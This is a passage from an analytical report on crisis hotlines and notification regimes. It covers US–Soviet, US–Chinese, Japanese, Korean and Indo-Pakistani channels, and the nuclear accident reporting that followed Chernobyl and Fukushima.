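The six replies took about ten hours, and 63 per cent of that time went on deciding what to say. Transmitting and translating the incoming messages took under 20 per cent, so a faster machine would have saved little time. Having a frightened president and all of his advisers in one room saved a great deal. Staff also took less time to send a reply once it was approved, down from as much as 38 minutes earlier in the week to four on 10 June. They may have been learning, or the messages may have been shorter and more urgent.

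A later classification of the week's messages by purpose counted 85.7 per cent as crisis management, 4.8 per cent as threats and 9.5 per cent as mixed or unclear. Those percentages fit 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21, one more than the official twenty, but they don't identify the extra message. Twenty is also not an exact count of messages between the leaders, since *The Liberty Incident* attributes nine to Kosygin, ten to Johnson and one to the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk. The discrepancy hardly matters, because either total includes only one outright threat. The larger problem is that the coding gives every message equal weight, although the one threat produced the most dangerous hours of the week.

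### Pressure in 1971 and 1979, and silence in 1983

Later presidents also used the line to put pressure on Moscow. During the war between India and Pakistan in 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that its purpose was "to keep up the pressure". President Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Neither message warned of an accident or cleared up a misunderstanding. They may still have been useful, because an adversary who learns early how seriously Washington takes something has a chance to adjust. But a government that mostly receives complaints over an emergency line has less reason to treat the next message as a sign of a shared problem.

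The autumn of 1983 was perhaps the most dangerous period since the Cuban missile crisis, but no message about its events is known to have passed over the Moscow–Washington line. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September and how the Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles on 26 September. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet colonel, decided not to pass the alarm on as real. In November, NATO's Able Archer exercise rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet officers misread some of the communications as possible preparations for a real strike and raised the readiness of some forces.

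The Americans could hardly have reassured the Soviet leadership, because they did not know how frightened it was. Their intelligence agencies established that only in a 1990 review. The Soviet leaders did know, but asking whether NATO was about to attack would have revealed their fear, and they would have expected the answer "no" whether or not an attack was coming. So each side had a reason not to use an emergency line, however well the equipment worked. A routine notice to Moscow before the exercise would have been more likely to help. The two governments later agreed to give at least 14 days' notice of major strategic exercises involving heavy bombers.

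### The centres that send messages every day

Routine notices of that kind needed a different channel. In the early 1980s, two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed centres in both capitals that would watch for nuclear incidents, exchange information and discuss nuclear doctrine. Washington and Moscow signed a narrower version in September 1987. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, citing CIA reports on the talks, say that the American delegation suggested several roles and that the Soviet delegation wanted to limit the centres to nuclear matters. Some commentators blamed the Reagan administration for the narrower scope.

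The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defence. The State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) counts 1,800 treaty messages by the end of 1988, almost all about the new treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Staff are on duty day and night, translate incoming messages at once, and test the line every two hours with a person at the other end. The American centre now exchanges messages with more than 50 other governments and organisations, about chemical weapons, conventional forces and cyber incidents as well as nuclear matters.

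Most messages follow formats that negotiators agreed years earlier. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe these messages as in effect authorised in advance, so the duty officer does not need to reach a senior official each time. This largely removes the need for clearance, which took up so much time in June 1967. Advance authorisation works because the content is predictable. Officials have no reason to hesitate over a notice that a bomber has moved to another base, but they cannot authorise in advance an admission that nobody foresaw.

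The centres can also carry unplanned messages. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness, while the military link from the Pentagon to Moscow was down. The deputy secretary of state sent a short note through the centre explaining that the alert was due to the emergency and "not directed at Russia". The channel worked because it was already staffed, but it is unclear how much the note changed. President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day, and anyone watching television could see why the Americans were on alert.

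Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a failure in January 1995, when Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran Russia's warning radars. President Yeltsin and the military leadership considered for several minutes whether to activate the cases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice to the Russian centre would have prevented the scare. That is plausible because the centre is inside the defence ministry, so the message would not have had to pass from one ministry to another. Someone in the defence ministry would still have had to tell the radar crews.

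In 2013 the United States and Russia added cyber incidents to the channel's subjects. American newspapers reported that on 31 October 2016, about a week before the presidential election, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the vote and to state that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace. Officials described the Russian answer as noncommittal. Because the interference was deliberate, there was no misunderstanding to correct, and a channel built to deal with accidents could do little more than put the warning on record. No large-scale attack on voting systems was visible on election day, but outsiders cannot tell whether Moscow had planned one.

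Most of the later messages exchanged with Russia were sent under the New START treaty, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. From 2017 to 2022 the American centre received between 677 and 1,035 notices a year from Russia under the treaty, and sent between 1,027 and 1,514. TIME reported that Russian messages of all kinds exceeded 1,000 a year until March 2023. Russia had suspended the treaty the month before, and its daily updates on nuclear forces stopped. The United States continued to send its own notices until June 2023, hoping that Russia would return. Officials expected Russian notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. Warnings of ballistic missile launches continued under a separate 1988 agreement, as did the test messages, and both centres remained staffed.

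New START expired in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), published in July, reports that Russian officials have reaffirmed their commitment to launch notifications and nuclear crisis communication with the United States. It gives no traffic figures. A bill in Congress would write the American centre into law, which suggests that some members do not want its survival to depend on the executive branch. Washington has also proposed launch notices and crisis communication among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, without consensus so far, and China reportedly gave the United States little warning of a submarine missile test on 6 July. (The record of American–Chinese military lines comes in the next section.)

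Only some of the centres' routine work survived the worst break in relations since the Cold War. Staffing and testing continued, probably because they cost little and commit neither government to anything. Most of the information exchange stopped because it depended on a treaty that one government decided to suspend.

### A channel between ships

A captain with a foreign warship a hundred metres away cannot wait for either capital to respond. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly followed, blocked and buzzed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

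The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the two governments signed in Moscow in May 1972, gave crews rules and a way to communicate. Ships had to stay clear of the other navy's formations. Commanders could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Ships used the International Code of Signals, sent by flag, lamp or radio, to announce what they were doing. The navies later added a special table of signals for manoeuvres the code did not cover, such as preparing to launch aircraft or exercising with submarines nearby. Crews could use these signals without a translator or permission from their superiors. The navies also promised to broadcast warnings of dangerous exercises three to five days ahead.

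When something went wrong, the navies exchanged information through their naval attachés. Once a year, delegations of officers from the two navies met, alternating between the capitals, to review the year's incidents using photographs, film and logs. The meetings were private and mostly avoided politics, so an officer could admit a mistake without giving the other government a propaganda victory. Each navy also knew that its conduct would come up at the next meeting, which is almost the only penalty under the agreement.

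The most commonly quoted counts, from American naval officials, are roughly a hundred serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and fewer than half that number within about a decade. Other changes may explain part of the fall. The leaders signed the first treaty limiting nuclear missiles at the same Moscow summit, so relations were improving anyway. The American war in Vietnam, which had brought the two fleets close together in Asian waters, was winding down. Negotiations had begun because the late 1960s were unusually bad, so a return to more ordinary years would have looked like success. The definition of a serious incident may also have changed, since after 1972 officers could compare events with an agreed list of forbidden acts.

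The agreement probably did reduce dangerous behaviour, although nobody can say by how much. The Soviet navy was growing and going further from home in the 1970s, so without an agreement one would expect more encounters. The two navies also kept holding talks in the early 1980s, after relations had soured and much other contact had stopped. The agreement worked less well when a government wanted a collision. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to contest their right to pass through Soviet coastal waters, although the crews understood each other perfectly well.

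### Whether the line would survive a war, and whether it is mainly a symbol

Planners also wanted to use the Moscow–Washington line to limit or end a nuclear war, but a Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive any but the most limited nuclear exchange. Ball wrote in 1991 that it "is not designed to survive or function in a war environment". It ends in the two capitals, which are among the most likely targets, and the satellites, ground stations and people it relies on would also be at risk. Ball found this ironic, because most of the casualties in an escalating war would come after the line had probably failed.

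Ball's criticism may be out of date, because it concerns the system used before the computer network of 2008, and the details of the present one are secret. Miller doubts that it is, and cites a more recent judgement that parts of today's nuclear communications would probably fail under real stress. The known uses do not settle the question, because all of them took place while the two superpowers were at peace. Taylor and Bean describe CATALINK, a project to rebuild hotlines with open-source technology that leaders could carry. Portable equipment would solve the problem of fixed terminals in target cities, but it would help to end a war only if somebody with authority over the weapons was alive at each end and wanted to stop.

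The other objection is that the line's value is mainly symbolic. Leaders now have many other ways to reach each other, such as telephone and e-mail, and even during the Cold War governments sometimes used the line when quicker routes were open. Taylor and Bean argue that much of what governments do with hotlines goes beyond passing information. Agreeing to build one, for example, signals that both sides take accidental war seriously. Sceptics can reply that governments may want hotlines for prestige, and that a symbol may make them feel safer than they are.

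The 1967 record suggests that the line's symbolism had practical effects. The Soviet embassy had the news about the Liberty's aircraft more than an hour before Johnson's message reached Moscow, yet Johnson told Kosygin that he should also have it urgently and directly. Kosygin's staff would not begin the exchange until the president was at the machine. On 10 June a message on the line brought the president and his senior advisers into one room within minutes, which an ordinary telegram might not have done. Using the line showed that a message came from one leader and needed an answer from the other. A government that used it for everyday complaints would gradually lose that advantage.

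## Calls that went unanswered

In June 1967 Johnson and Kosygin answered each other within hours. Other governments have had working lines and heard nothing back, most often when Washington was trying to reach Beijing. Sometimes nobody picked up. In other cases a duty officer promised to ask a superior, or a minister refused to talk. Once, the government that had something to explain never called.

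### Washington calling Beijing

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin had agreed on a secure telephone link a year earlier, but Jiang refused Clinton's call for several days (Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026), and China suspended military contacts. A faster connection would probably not have helped. Clinton had already apologised in public, so Jiang knew roughly what he would hear, and many Chinese officials did not believe the bombing was an accident. A government that had meant to hit the embassy would have offered the same apology, which is Fearon's problem of cheap talk. Washington later paid compensation for the victims and the building, which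 was a costlier signal than an apology.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited 12 hours for the foreign ministry to answer his call, and in that time Washington did not know the crew's condition. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, add that calls on the presidential link also went unanswered, though Freeman and McFarland mention only the ambassador's. China held the crew for 11 days, until ordinary diplomacy settled the dispute with a letter of regret signed by Prueher.

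The American and Chinese militaries had no line of their own until February 2008, when Beijing agreed to the Defense Telephone Link after years of American requests. To use it, one capital sends the other a request, and officials then arrange an encrypted call or, since 2015, a videoconference. In Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, recalls that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to ring back once their leaders were ready, and nothing happened. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the American navy, says that the telephone "just rang". Officials from the two militaries did not speak until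 about 24 hours later.

The 48-hour notice rule that writers on the link, including Karson and Koh, often blame for unanswered calls does not apply in emergencies. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex that the two militaries negotiated, lets a caller in a crisis request a call without advance notice. The other side should reply yes or no in writing within 24 hours, and either side can propose a substitute if the officer requested is away. Ideally the call takes place within 48 hours of the request. The rules therefore allow Chinese officials to accept an American call within minutes, but also to refuse it, because the mechanism is voluntary. The written request must give a reason, name both callers and propose a main and a reserve time, which suits a scheduled call better than an emergency such as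 an imminent collision between ships.

When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mark Milley, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China cancelled other military talks but did not formally suspend the telephone link. Karson and Koh think the cancellations made the link unusable in practice.

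Six months later an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours Austin asked to speak to Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister, and Wei declined. Beijing did answer the request, though people often list this as an unanswered call. A defence ministry spokesperson said publicly that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and had seriously violated international norms.

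A commentary from RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies, says a quick call could have solved the balloon affair. That is probably true of a call from Beijing to Washington a week earlier. China said the balloon was a civilian weather craft that had drifted off course. If so, Beijing had days to tell Washington before people in Montana saw it. By the time Austin asked to talk, the balloon was in the sea, and he could do little except explain what had already happened.

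Unlike a written message, a telephone call also needs the consent of the person at the other end. On a written line like the one between Moscow and Washington, Austin's text would have reached Beijing whether or not Wei wished to discuss it.

Another quarrel, in May 2021, was about who should talk to whom. American officials told reporters that the office of Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, had tried three times to reach China's top military officer and failed. According to the San Juan Daily Star, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* replied that Beijing had offered Austin a conversation with the defence minister. The two ministers have different jobs despite their matching titles. *How the Japan-China Hotline Can Help Stop Crisis from Turning into Conflict*, from the United States Institute of Peace, a research body that Congress funded, notes that a Chinese defence minister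 lacks the standing that his Japanese counterpart has in Tokyo. Austin wanted to speak to somebody who could give orders, but his request may have looked to Beijing like a breach of protocol.

The link's best-known success came in autumn 2020. American officials learned, partly through unofficial contacts, that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack around the American presidential election. According to Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Milley spoke to his counterpart and reportedly promised to call him beforehand if an attack were coming. Freeman and McFarland think this reassured the Chinese side, who had wanted to hear from him.

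### Talks with a calendar

The two armed forces also have an older arrangement that doesn't depend on anyone answering a telephone. Their defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. According to UDN's *川習會後 中美夏威夷舉行海上軍事安全磋商機制工作小組會議* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, it was the first confidence-building measure between the two militaries. It provides for an annual meeting of generals and admirals as well as working groups, and delegations usually meet twice a year. Officers review recent encounters at sea and in the air and, since 2014, how well crews have followed an agreed code of behaviour for such encounters. The American and Soviet navies reviewed their incidents in much the same way.

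The American–Chinese talks have been easier to stop than the American–Soviet ones were. A meeting planned for December 2020 did not take place, and each side blamed the other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021). The two sides met in December 2021, but China suspended the meetings in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two presidents met in San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to restore the talks. Officers met again in Honolulu in April 2024 and have met twice a year since.

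Their latest meeting took place in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, while Presidents Trump and Xi were holding a summit in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the officers reviewed the year's encounters and agreed on topics for 2027. A separate working group on crisis communication, set up in 2020, held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November. So the talks are going fairly well at the moment, as are relations between the two presidents.

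It is hard to say how much the meetings improve safety. The Pentagon counted at least nine unsafe encounters over the South China Sea between March and May 2020, despite the code. It later counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Suspending the talks for about half of that time may have done harm, but the increase began while officers were still meeting, and American commanders reported an improvement soon after the San Francisco summit, months before the talks resumed. A decision by top leaders probably mattered more than the meetings. Through the meetings, officers can learn which manoeuvres alarm the other side and get to know people they might later need to ring.

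### The Japanese line in December 2025

Japan and China began a maritime and aerial communication mechanism in 2018 and added a line between their defence ministries in March 2023. On 6 December 2025 a fighter from the Chinese carrier Liaoning directed its radar at Japanese fighters near Okinawa twice, for about three minutes and then for about half an hour. Pilots use radar both to search and to aim missiles. Three days later Jiji Press' *Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (2025) quoted unnamed sources who said the line did not appear to be working.

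There is little public evidence that the line failed that day, and people may not have tried to use it. No official has said that Tokyo called and Beijing refused the call. Newsday (2025) reported that the government's chief spokesman declined to say whether anyone had used the line. Tokyo has disclosed only one call on it, a 20-minute conversation between the two ministers in May 2023.

The two navies did exchange some information by radio. A Chinese outlet released a recording in which a Chinese ship told a Japanese ship, in Chinese and English, that flight training was about to start, and the Japanese ship acknowledged the message. *Japan Ministry of Defense Statement on the Radar Incident* (2025) confirms that a Japanese vessel received a short communication that day. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, objected that it lacked "sufficient information" to avoid danger, according to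 Jiji Press's *Koizumi Raps China's Info Prior to Radar Incident as Insufficient* (2025). The notice contained too little to act on, since word of flight training does not prepare a pilot for half an hour of radar.

Earlier episodes are better evidence against the line. Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls* lists several. In July 2024 a Japanese destroyer strayed into Chinese waters, and a month later a Chinese military aircraft entered Japanese airspace. Chinese fighters later flew very close to Japanese patrol planes, once within about 45 metres. Japanese officials say they asked for senior-level talks over the line and Beijing did not agree. They also say Beijing insisted on a clause allowing up to 48 hours before talks begin, although most such incidents are over in minutes. These accounts come from frustrated Japanese officials and include no Chinese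 reply, but they are specific and resemble what American officials describe.

### Selective silence in Korea

North Korea is the clearest example of a government leaving calls unanswered as a matter of policy. Liaison officers from the two Koreas are supposed to call each other across the border every morning and afternoon. North Korea stopped answering in February 2016 and resumed in January 2018, before the Winter Olympics in the South. It cut the lines in June 2020 over leaflets that activists had floated across the border, then blew up the joint liaison office a week later. It restored the lines in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later over American–South Korean military exercises, resumed in October, and stopped again in April 2023. It was still not answering two years later.

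Calls rarely went unanswered because the telephones had failed. In October 2024 the North Korean army used a separate line to the American-led UN Command to say that it was about to fortify the border and wanted to avoid an accidental clash. In July 2025 Seoul sent word through the Command that it would return six North Koreans whose boats had drifted south. No reply came, but North Korean vessels were waiting at the handover point. The North had evidently received the message and acted on it, although a log of the calls would show only an unanswered message.

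The daily calls between Seoul and Pyongyang reveal a fault within hours, as the test messages on the Moscow–Washington line do, but they also give Pyongyang two chances a day to snub Seoul without penalty.

### A missile and a ceasefire in South Asia

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead, and nobody was hurt. The two armies' directors of military operations have had a hotline since the 1970s, and their staffs normally use it every week, but India did not use it to explain what had happened. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day, and India admitted only on 11 March that it had fired the missile by accident during maintenance. Later that year India dismissed three air force officers.

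The warning failed at the first step because India did not send it. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to give notice of ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but neither agreement covered a conventional cruise missile launched by mistake. India could still have telephoned. The simple model of notification set out earlier does not explain the delay well either, because the wreckage was lying in a Pakistani field and discovery was certain. A slow internal inquiry, or officers' fear for their careers, seems a more likely cause than a national decision to conceal the launch. Pakistan had tracked the missile on radar and held its fire. India had done nothing to encourage that restraint, which would have been harder to maintain during a week of fighting.

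On 7 May 2025, India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Indian director of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, says he tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart to explain that the strikes were aimed at terrorist sites, and that the Pakistanis brusquely turned him down. On 10 May, after heavy exchanges of missiles and drones, Pakistan asked for a call. India says Pakistani officers had technical trouble getting through. The two directors spoke at 3.35 p.m. Indian time and agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held, and the directors talked again on 12 May.

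It is hard to credit the telephone line with the decision to stop fighting, because the line and the officers were the same on 7 May and 10 May. By 10 May, however, Pakistan had hit back, both governments could tell their publics that they had won something, and further fighting looked dangerous to both. Several foreign governments were also pressing them to stop. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either country did, and Pakistan thanked him, while India insists that the two armies settled it themselves.

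Two officers who could pass the order straight to their forces did use the telephone to turn a general willingness into an exact hour and scope. Austin could not have done the same with Wei, since a Chinese defence minister does not command troops. The Indian and Pakistani staffs also knew each other's habits from weekly calls, but they had the same weekly calls in March 2022 and India still didn't ring.

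### Why Beijing does not pick up

American officials tend to see the silence as a political signal. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, accused China of opening and shutting channels to show pleasure or displeasure. The reason the Chinese ministry gave for refusing Austin fits this view well, and so does the 20-month suspension of the maritime talks. Washington has done similar things, suspending military ties after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and cancelling a visit to Beijing by the secretary of state over the balloon. The Congressional Research Service judged in January 2021 that China was limiting military contacts to signal displeasure less often than before, but that judgment looked premature 19 months later, when China suspended the maritime talks.

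Another explanation is that the people who answer are not authorised to say anything. Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese system in which orders flow down, officials below the top have little authority, and anyone who deals with foreigners on their own initiative risks a charge of foreign influence. Nobody wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a position, which may take days. Sedney's account of polite staff who had to check fits this. There was a smaller sign of it in the days after the radar incident. 相田 (2025), in *J-15 レーダー照射事案にみる中国軍の組織文化*, a paper from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, points out that the Chinese navy first blamed Japanese interference, the Chinese defence ministry then avoided the subject of radar, and the foreign ministry said a day later that it had been a search radar. If the three had not yet agreed on an account, a duty officer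 could hardly have given one to Tokyo.

Chinese writers and officials instead mostly blame the American idea of a hotline itself. They argue that a line for smoothing over close encounters makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to keep operating near China, much as seatbelts might encourage drivers to speed. Schelling's parachutists rest on the same reasoning. The Chinese navy's statement in Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) endorses communication between the two militaries but also condemns close-in reconnaissance and provocations in the name of free navigation. Beijing would rather address what it regards as the root cause, Washington's refusal to respect its political system and core interests, and let crisis procedures rest on better relations.

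Two Chinese scholars whom Freeman and McFarland cite put more weight on military strength. Hu Bo, of Peking University, argues that China cannot be as open as the United States because it is the weaker power, whereas Washington and Moscow were roughly equal. Wu Riqiang, of Tsinghua University, says that Beijing puts secrecy and building its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. These arguments reasonably explain China's caution towards the United States, but not its silence towards weaker neighbours. The Philippine coast guard declared its line to China defunct in 2023 after repeated failures, including one on the day a Chinese vessel fired a water cannon at a Philippine supply boat.

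Chinese opinion varies. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has praised the American–Soviet naval agreement of 1972 as a model, and at the November 2026 summit Xi called for mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention. Sceptics can answer that Beijing has always liked negotiating such mechanisms. Freeman and McFarland think it values the talks as a way to repair relations after a crisis and does not mean to use the resulting mechanisms in the next one.

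The length of each silence helps to tell the explanations apart. A wait of 12 hours in 2001 or 24 in 2009 looks like officials waiting for instructions. A refusal with a published reason, or a suspension that lasts until a summit, is a decision by people who had the clearance they needed. Clearance does not explain the successful call of 2020 well, since the staff and the rules were the same as in 2022. The Chinese objection to hotlines fits better, because Milley was reassuring China that the United States would not attack it, not explaining an American operation nearby. The call also fits the simplest explanation, that people take a call when they want what the caller has to offer, as was true in both Islamabad and Delhi on 10 May 2025.

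Secrecy may distort this picture. The Japanese government withholds its records out of concern for relations with China, and American officials have more reason to complain about a refused call than to publicise an ordinary one.

### What a better design could change

Better design can do more about clearance than about the other obstacles. Ruhl, cited by Freeman and McFarland, proposes a text-only line on which the receiving side can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior officer could then confirm that the warning had arrived, without committing the government to anything, while the leadership decided what to do. The written warning would also get through without a minister first having to agree to a conversation. The 2015 annex shows the limits of written procedures, though. It already allowed calls without notice and substitutes for absent officers, but it did not help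 in 2022 or 2023. Unless Beijing's own rules protect the officer who acknowledges a message, an acknowledgement will need as much permission as a reply.

A government that wants to send a signal by silence will find a way, but designers can make a channel less attractive for that purpose. Ignoring a small technical line that never appears in the news draws little attention. American and Chinese ambassadors kept up quiet talks from the 1950s until Kissinger's visit in 1971, although their governments did not recognise each other. Karson and Koh would house a channel in civilian agencies because military ones are more exposed to politics. That helps only somewhat, since Beijing also broke off civilian talks on climate in August 2022.

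If a government thinks the channel rewards bad behaviour, narrowing the subject might persuade it to take part, but no equipment will. Beijing has less reason to object to a notice about a stray missile or a runaway computer system than to a phone call about a surveillance flight, because it can receive the notice without accepting the flight. But the narrower channel would leave out the close encounters at sea and in the air that American commanders most want to talk about.

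## The duty to report a nuclear accident, from Chernobyl to the present

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. No general treaty obliged the Soviet government to tell its neighbours, and it did not announce the accident until 9 p.m. on Monday, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. By then Swedish instruments had detected the fallout.

### How Sweden found out

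At half past seven on Monday morning, Swedish time (two hours behind Moscow), managers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station learned that a radiation detector had reacted to an employee's shoes, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. They could not find the source, and about an hour later they began sending some 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away. The contamination was on the ground outside, where the workers had walked.

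The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), written that summer, describes the next few hours. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m. and convened its emergency group at 10:30. Similar reports soon came from a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast, and then from Finland and Denmark. The defence research institute, which ran air filters to verify bans on nuclear tests, was alerted at 12:15. Its scientists analysed a fresh sample from Stockholm and concluded from the mixture of radioactive elements that the source was a reactor, because fuel that has been in a reactor for months contains a different mixture from bomb debris. The weather service's daily calculation showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the Swedes had excluded their own reactors and had five candidate sites, including Chernobyl. Jensen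 and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout* reports that suspicion first fell on another of the five, the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, because it was much closer.

Time magazine reported that for six hours Soviet officials told the Scandinavians that nothing had happened. A newsreader on Moscow television then read out four sentences, naming the power station and admitting damage to one reactor but giving no time for the accident, no estimate of the radioactive release and no forecast. Neighbouring governments could not have planned a response with so little information.

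Sweden detected the cloud partly by luck, because the wind blew its way. But it also had 25 stations that had measured radiation from the ground continuously since the weapons tests of the late 1950s and early 1960s. Some of them registered the cloud on 27 April, but nobody began collecting their data systematically until the next morning, after the alarm at Forsmark. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that crisis governance works best when it can draw on existing institutions and monitoring. Sweden is a good example, though its stations' data became useful only once people had a reason to check it.

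The delay did Sweden little harm. The authorities kept cows indoors where the grass was contaminated and considered few other measures necessary. People in Ukraine, Belarus and western Russia needed the warning far more. Many children there drank contaminated milk in the first weeks, and thousands later developed thyroid cancer. An agreement between governments to warn each other does not oblige them to warn their own citizens.

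### What the two conventions require

The IAEA's members adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986. One of them, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, needed the consent of only three states and took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, including the World Health Organization and a few other international bodies.

The Early Notification Convention sets no numerical threshold for how likely a release must be, or how much it must matter to another country, before a state has to report it. The state that had the accident therefore decides whether the duty applies. Article 3 covers reports that the convention does not require.

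A government with a duty to report must notify both the IAEA and the countries at risk. The IAEA passes the first notice to all its members but sends the technical details that follow only to those that ask.

The penalties for failing to report an accident are weak. A state that thinks another has broken the rules can negotiate for a year and then go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out of that procedure when they join. Soviet Belarus, which received much of Chernobyl's fallout, opted out, as did Uzbekistan in 2025. The convention does not give the IAEA power to inspect a suspected accident uninvited.

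Under the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), any party can ask for help, even if the accident happened in another country, so a state affected by fallout from abroad can ask before the other country admits the accident. A government that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse or charge for its costs. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory and, unless it has opted out, agrees not to sue the helpers for damage they cause, except through wilful misconduct. These terms remove some reasons for refusing to help, but they do less to encourage reporting, because a government cannot know in advance what help it will get.

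### The centre in Vienna

The staff of each government's contact point must understand English, and each government names one or more authorities that may send and confirm official messages. Their counterpart at the IAEA is the Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which in 2011 had no round-the-clock staff. Outside working hours, the security control room at the United Nations complex received messages and called in specialists on reactors, radiation, security and natural disasters.

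Staff at the IAEA's emergency centre check that a message came from an official contact point and that it is clear and consistent. They then post it on a secure website open to governments and international organisations. An alert asks each recipient to acknowledge the message, so the centre can see who has not read it. These steps help recipients receive and understand a message, but give them little reason to believe it, because an official contact point can send a false statement that is clear and consistent. The IAEA also runs regular drills, which a later section covers.

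The country where an event happens rates its severity for the public on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs up to level 7. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The IAEA's inquiry, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, appeared in 2015 and drew on about 180 experts from 42 countries. Its volume on emergency response gives the times of the messages in universal time, nine hours behind Japan's.

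| Time, 11 March | Event | After the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| 05:46 | Earthquake | – |
| 06:42 | IAEA earthquake specialist alerts the duty manager | 56 min |
| 07:21 | IAEA reaches the Japanese nuclear regulator | 1 h 35 min |
| 08:06 | IAEA posts its first alert to governments | 2 h 20 min |
| 08:45 | First formal Japanese message, naming only the Onagawa plant | 2 h 59 min |
| 09:45 | Second message, also naming Fukushima Daiichi | 3 h 59 min |
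| 15:00 | IAEA starts answering governments' questions | 9 h 14 min |
| 20:02 | IAEA sends its first summary of the situation | 14 h 16 min |

During the Fukushima accident in 2011, the IAEA contacted Japan first, because its staff had noticed the earthquake. Japanese officials were dealing with a flooded coast, not hiding anything, and the plant had told Tokyo only at about 07:45 that it could not confirm that emergency cooling was working. That information took another two hours to reach Vienna. Many governments did not acknowledge the IAEA's first alert, and its staff had to telephone them.

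The first hydrogen explosion happened at 06:36 on 12 March, and television viewers saw it long before the IAEA sent governments its update at 09:43. After the second explosion, two days later, the IAEA sent confirmation within 44 minutes.

The bigger problem was that the official contact point no longer made the decisions. Under the agreed procedures the IAEA dealt with the regulator, while the Prime Minister's office ran the response from a headquarters that was not on the contact list. That headquarters published information that other countries could have used, but at first the IAEA did not receive it. Much of the early material consisted of press releases in Japanese, which IAEA staff translated unofficially because official translations would have taken longer. Communication improved after the IAEA's director general flew to Tokyo on 17 March and liaison officers moved there. Japan eventually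 sent more than 950 messages, but that total is a poor measure of what governments lacked in the first week.

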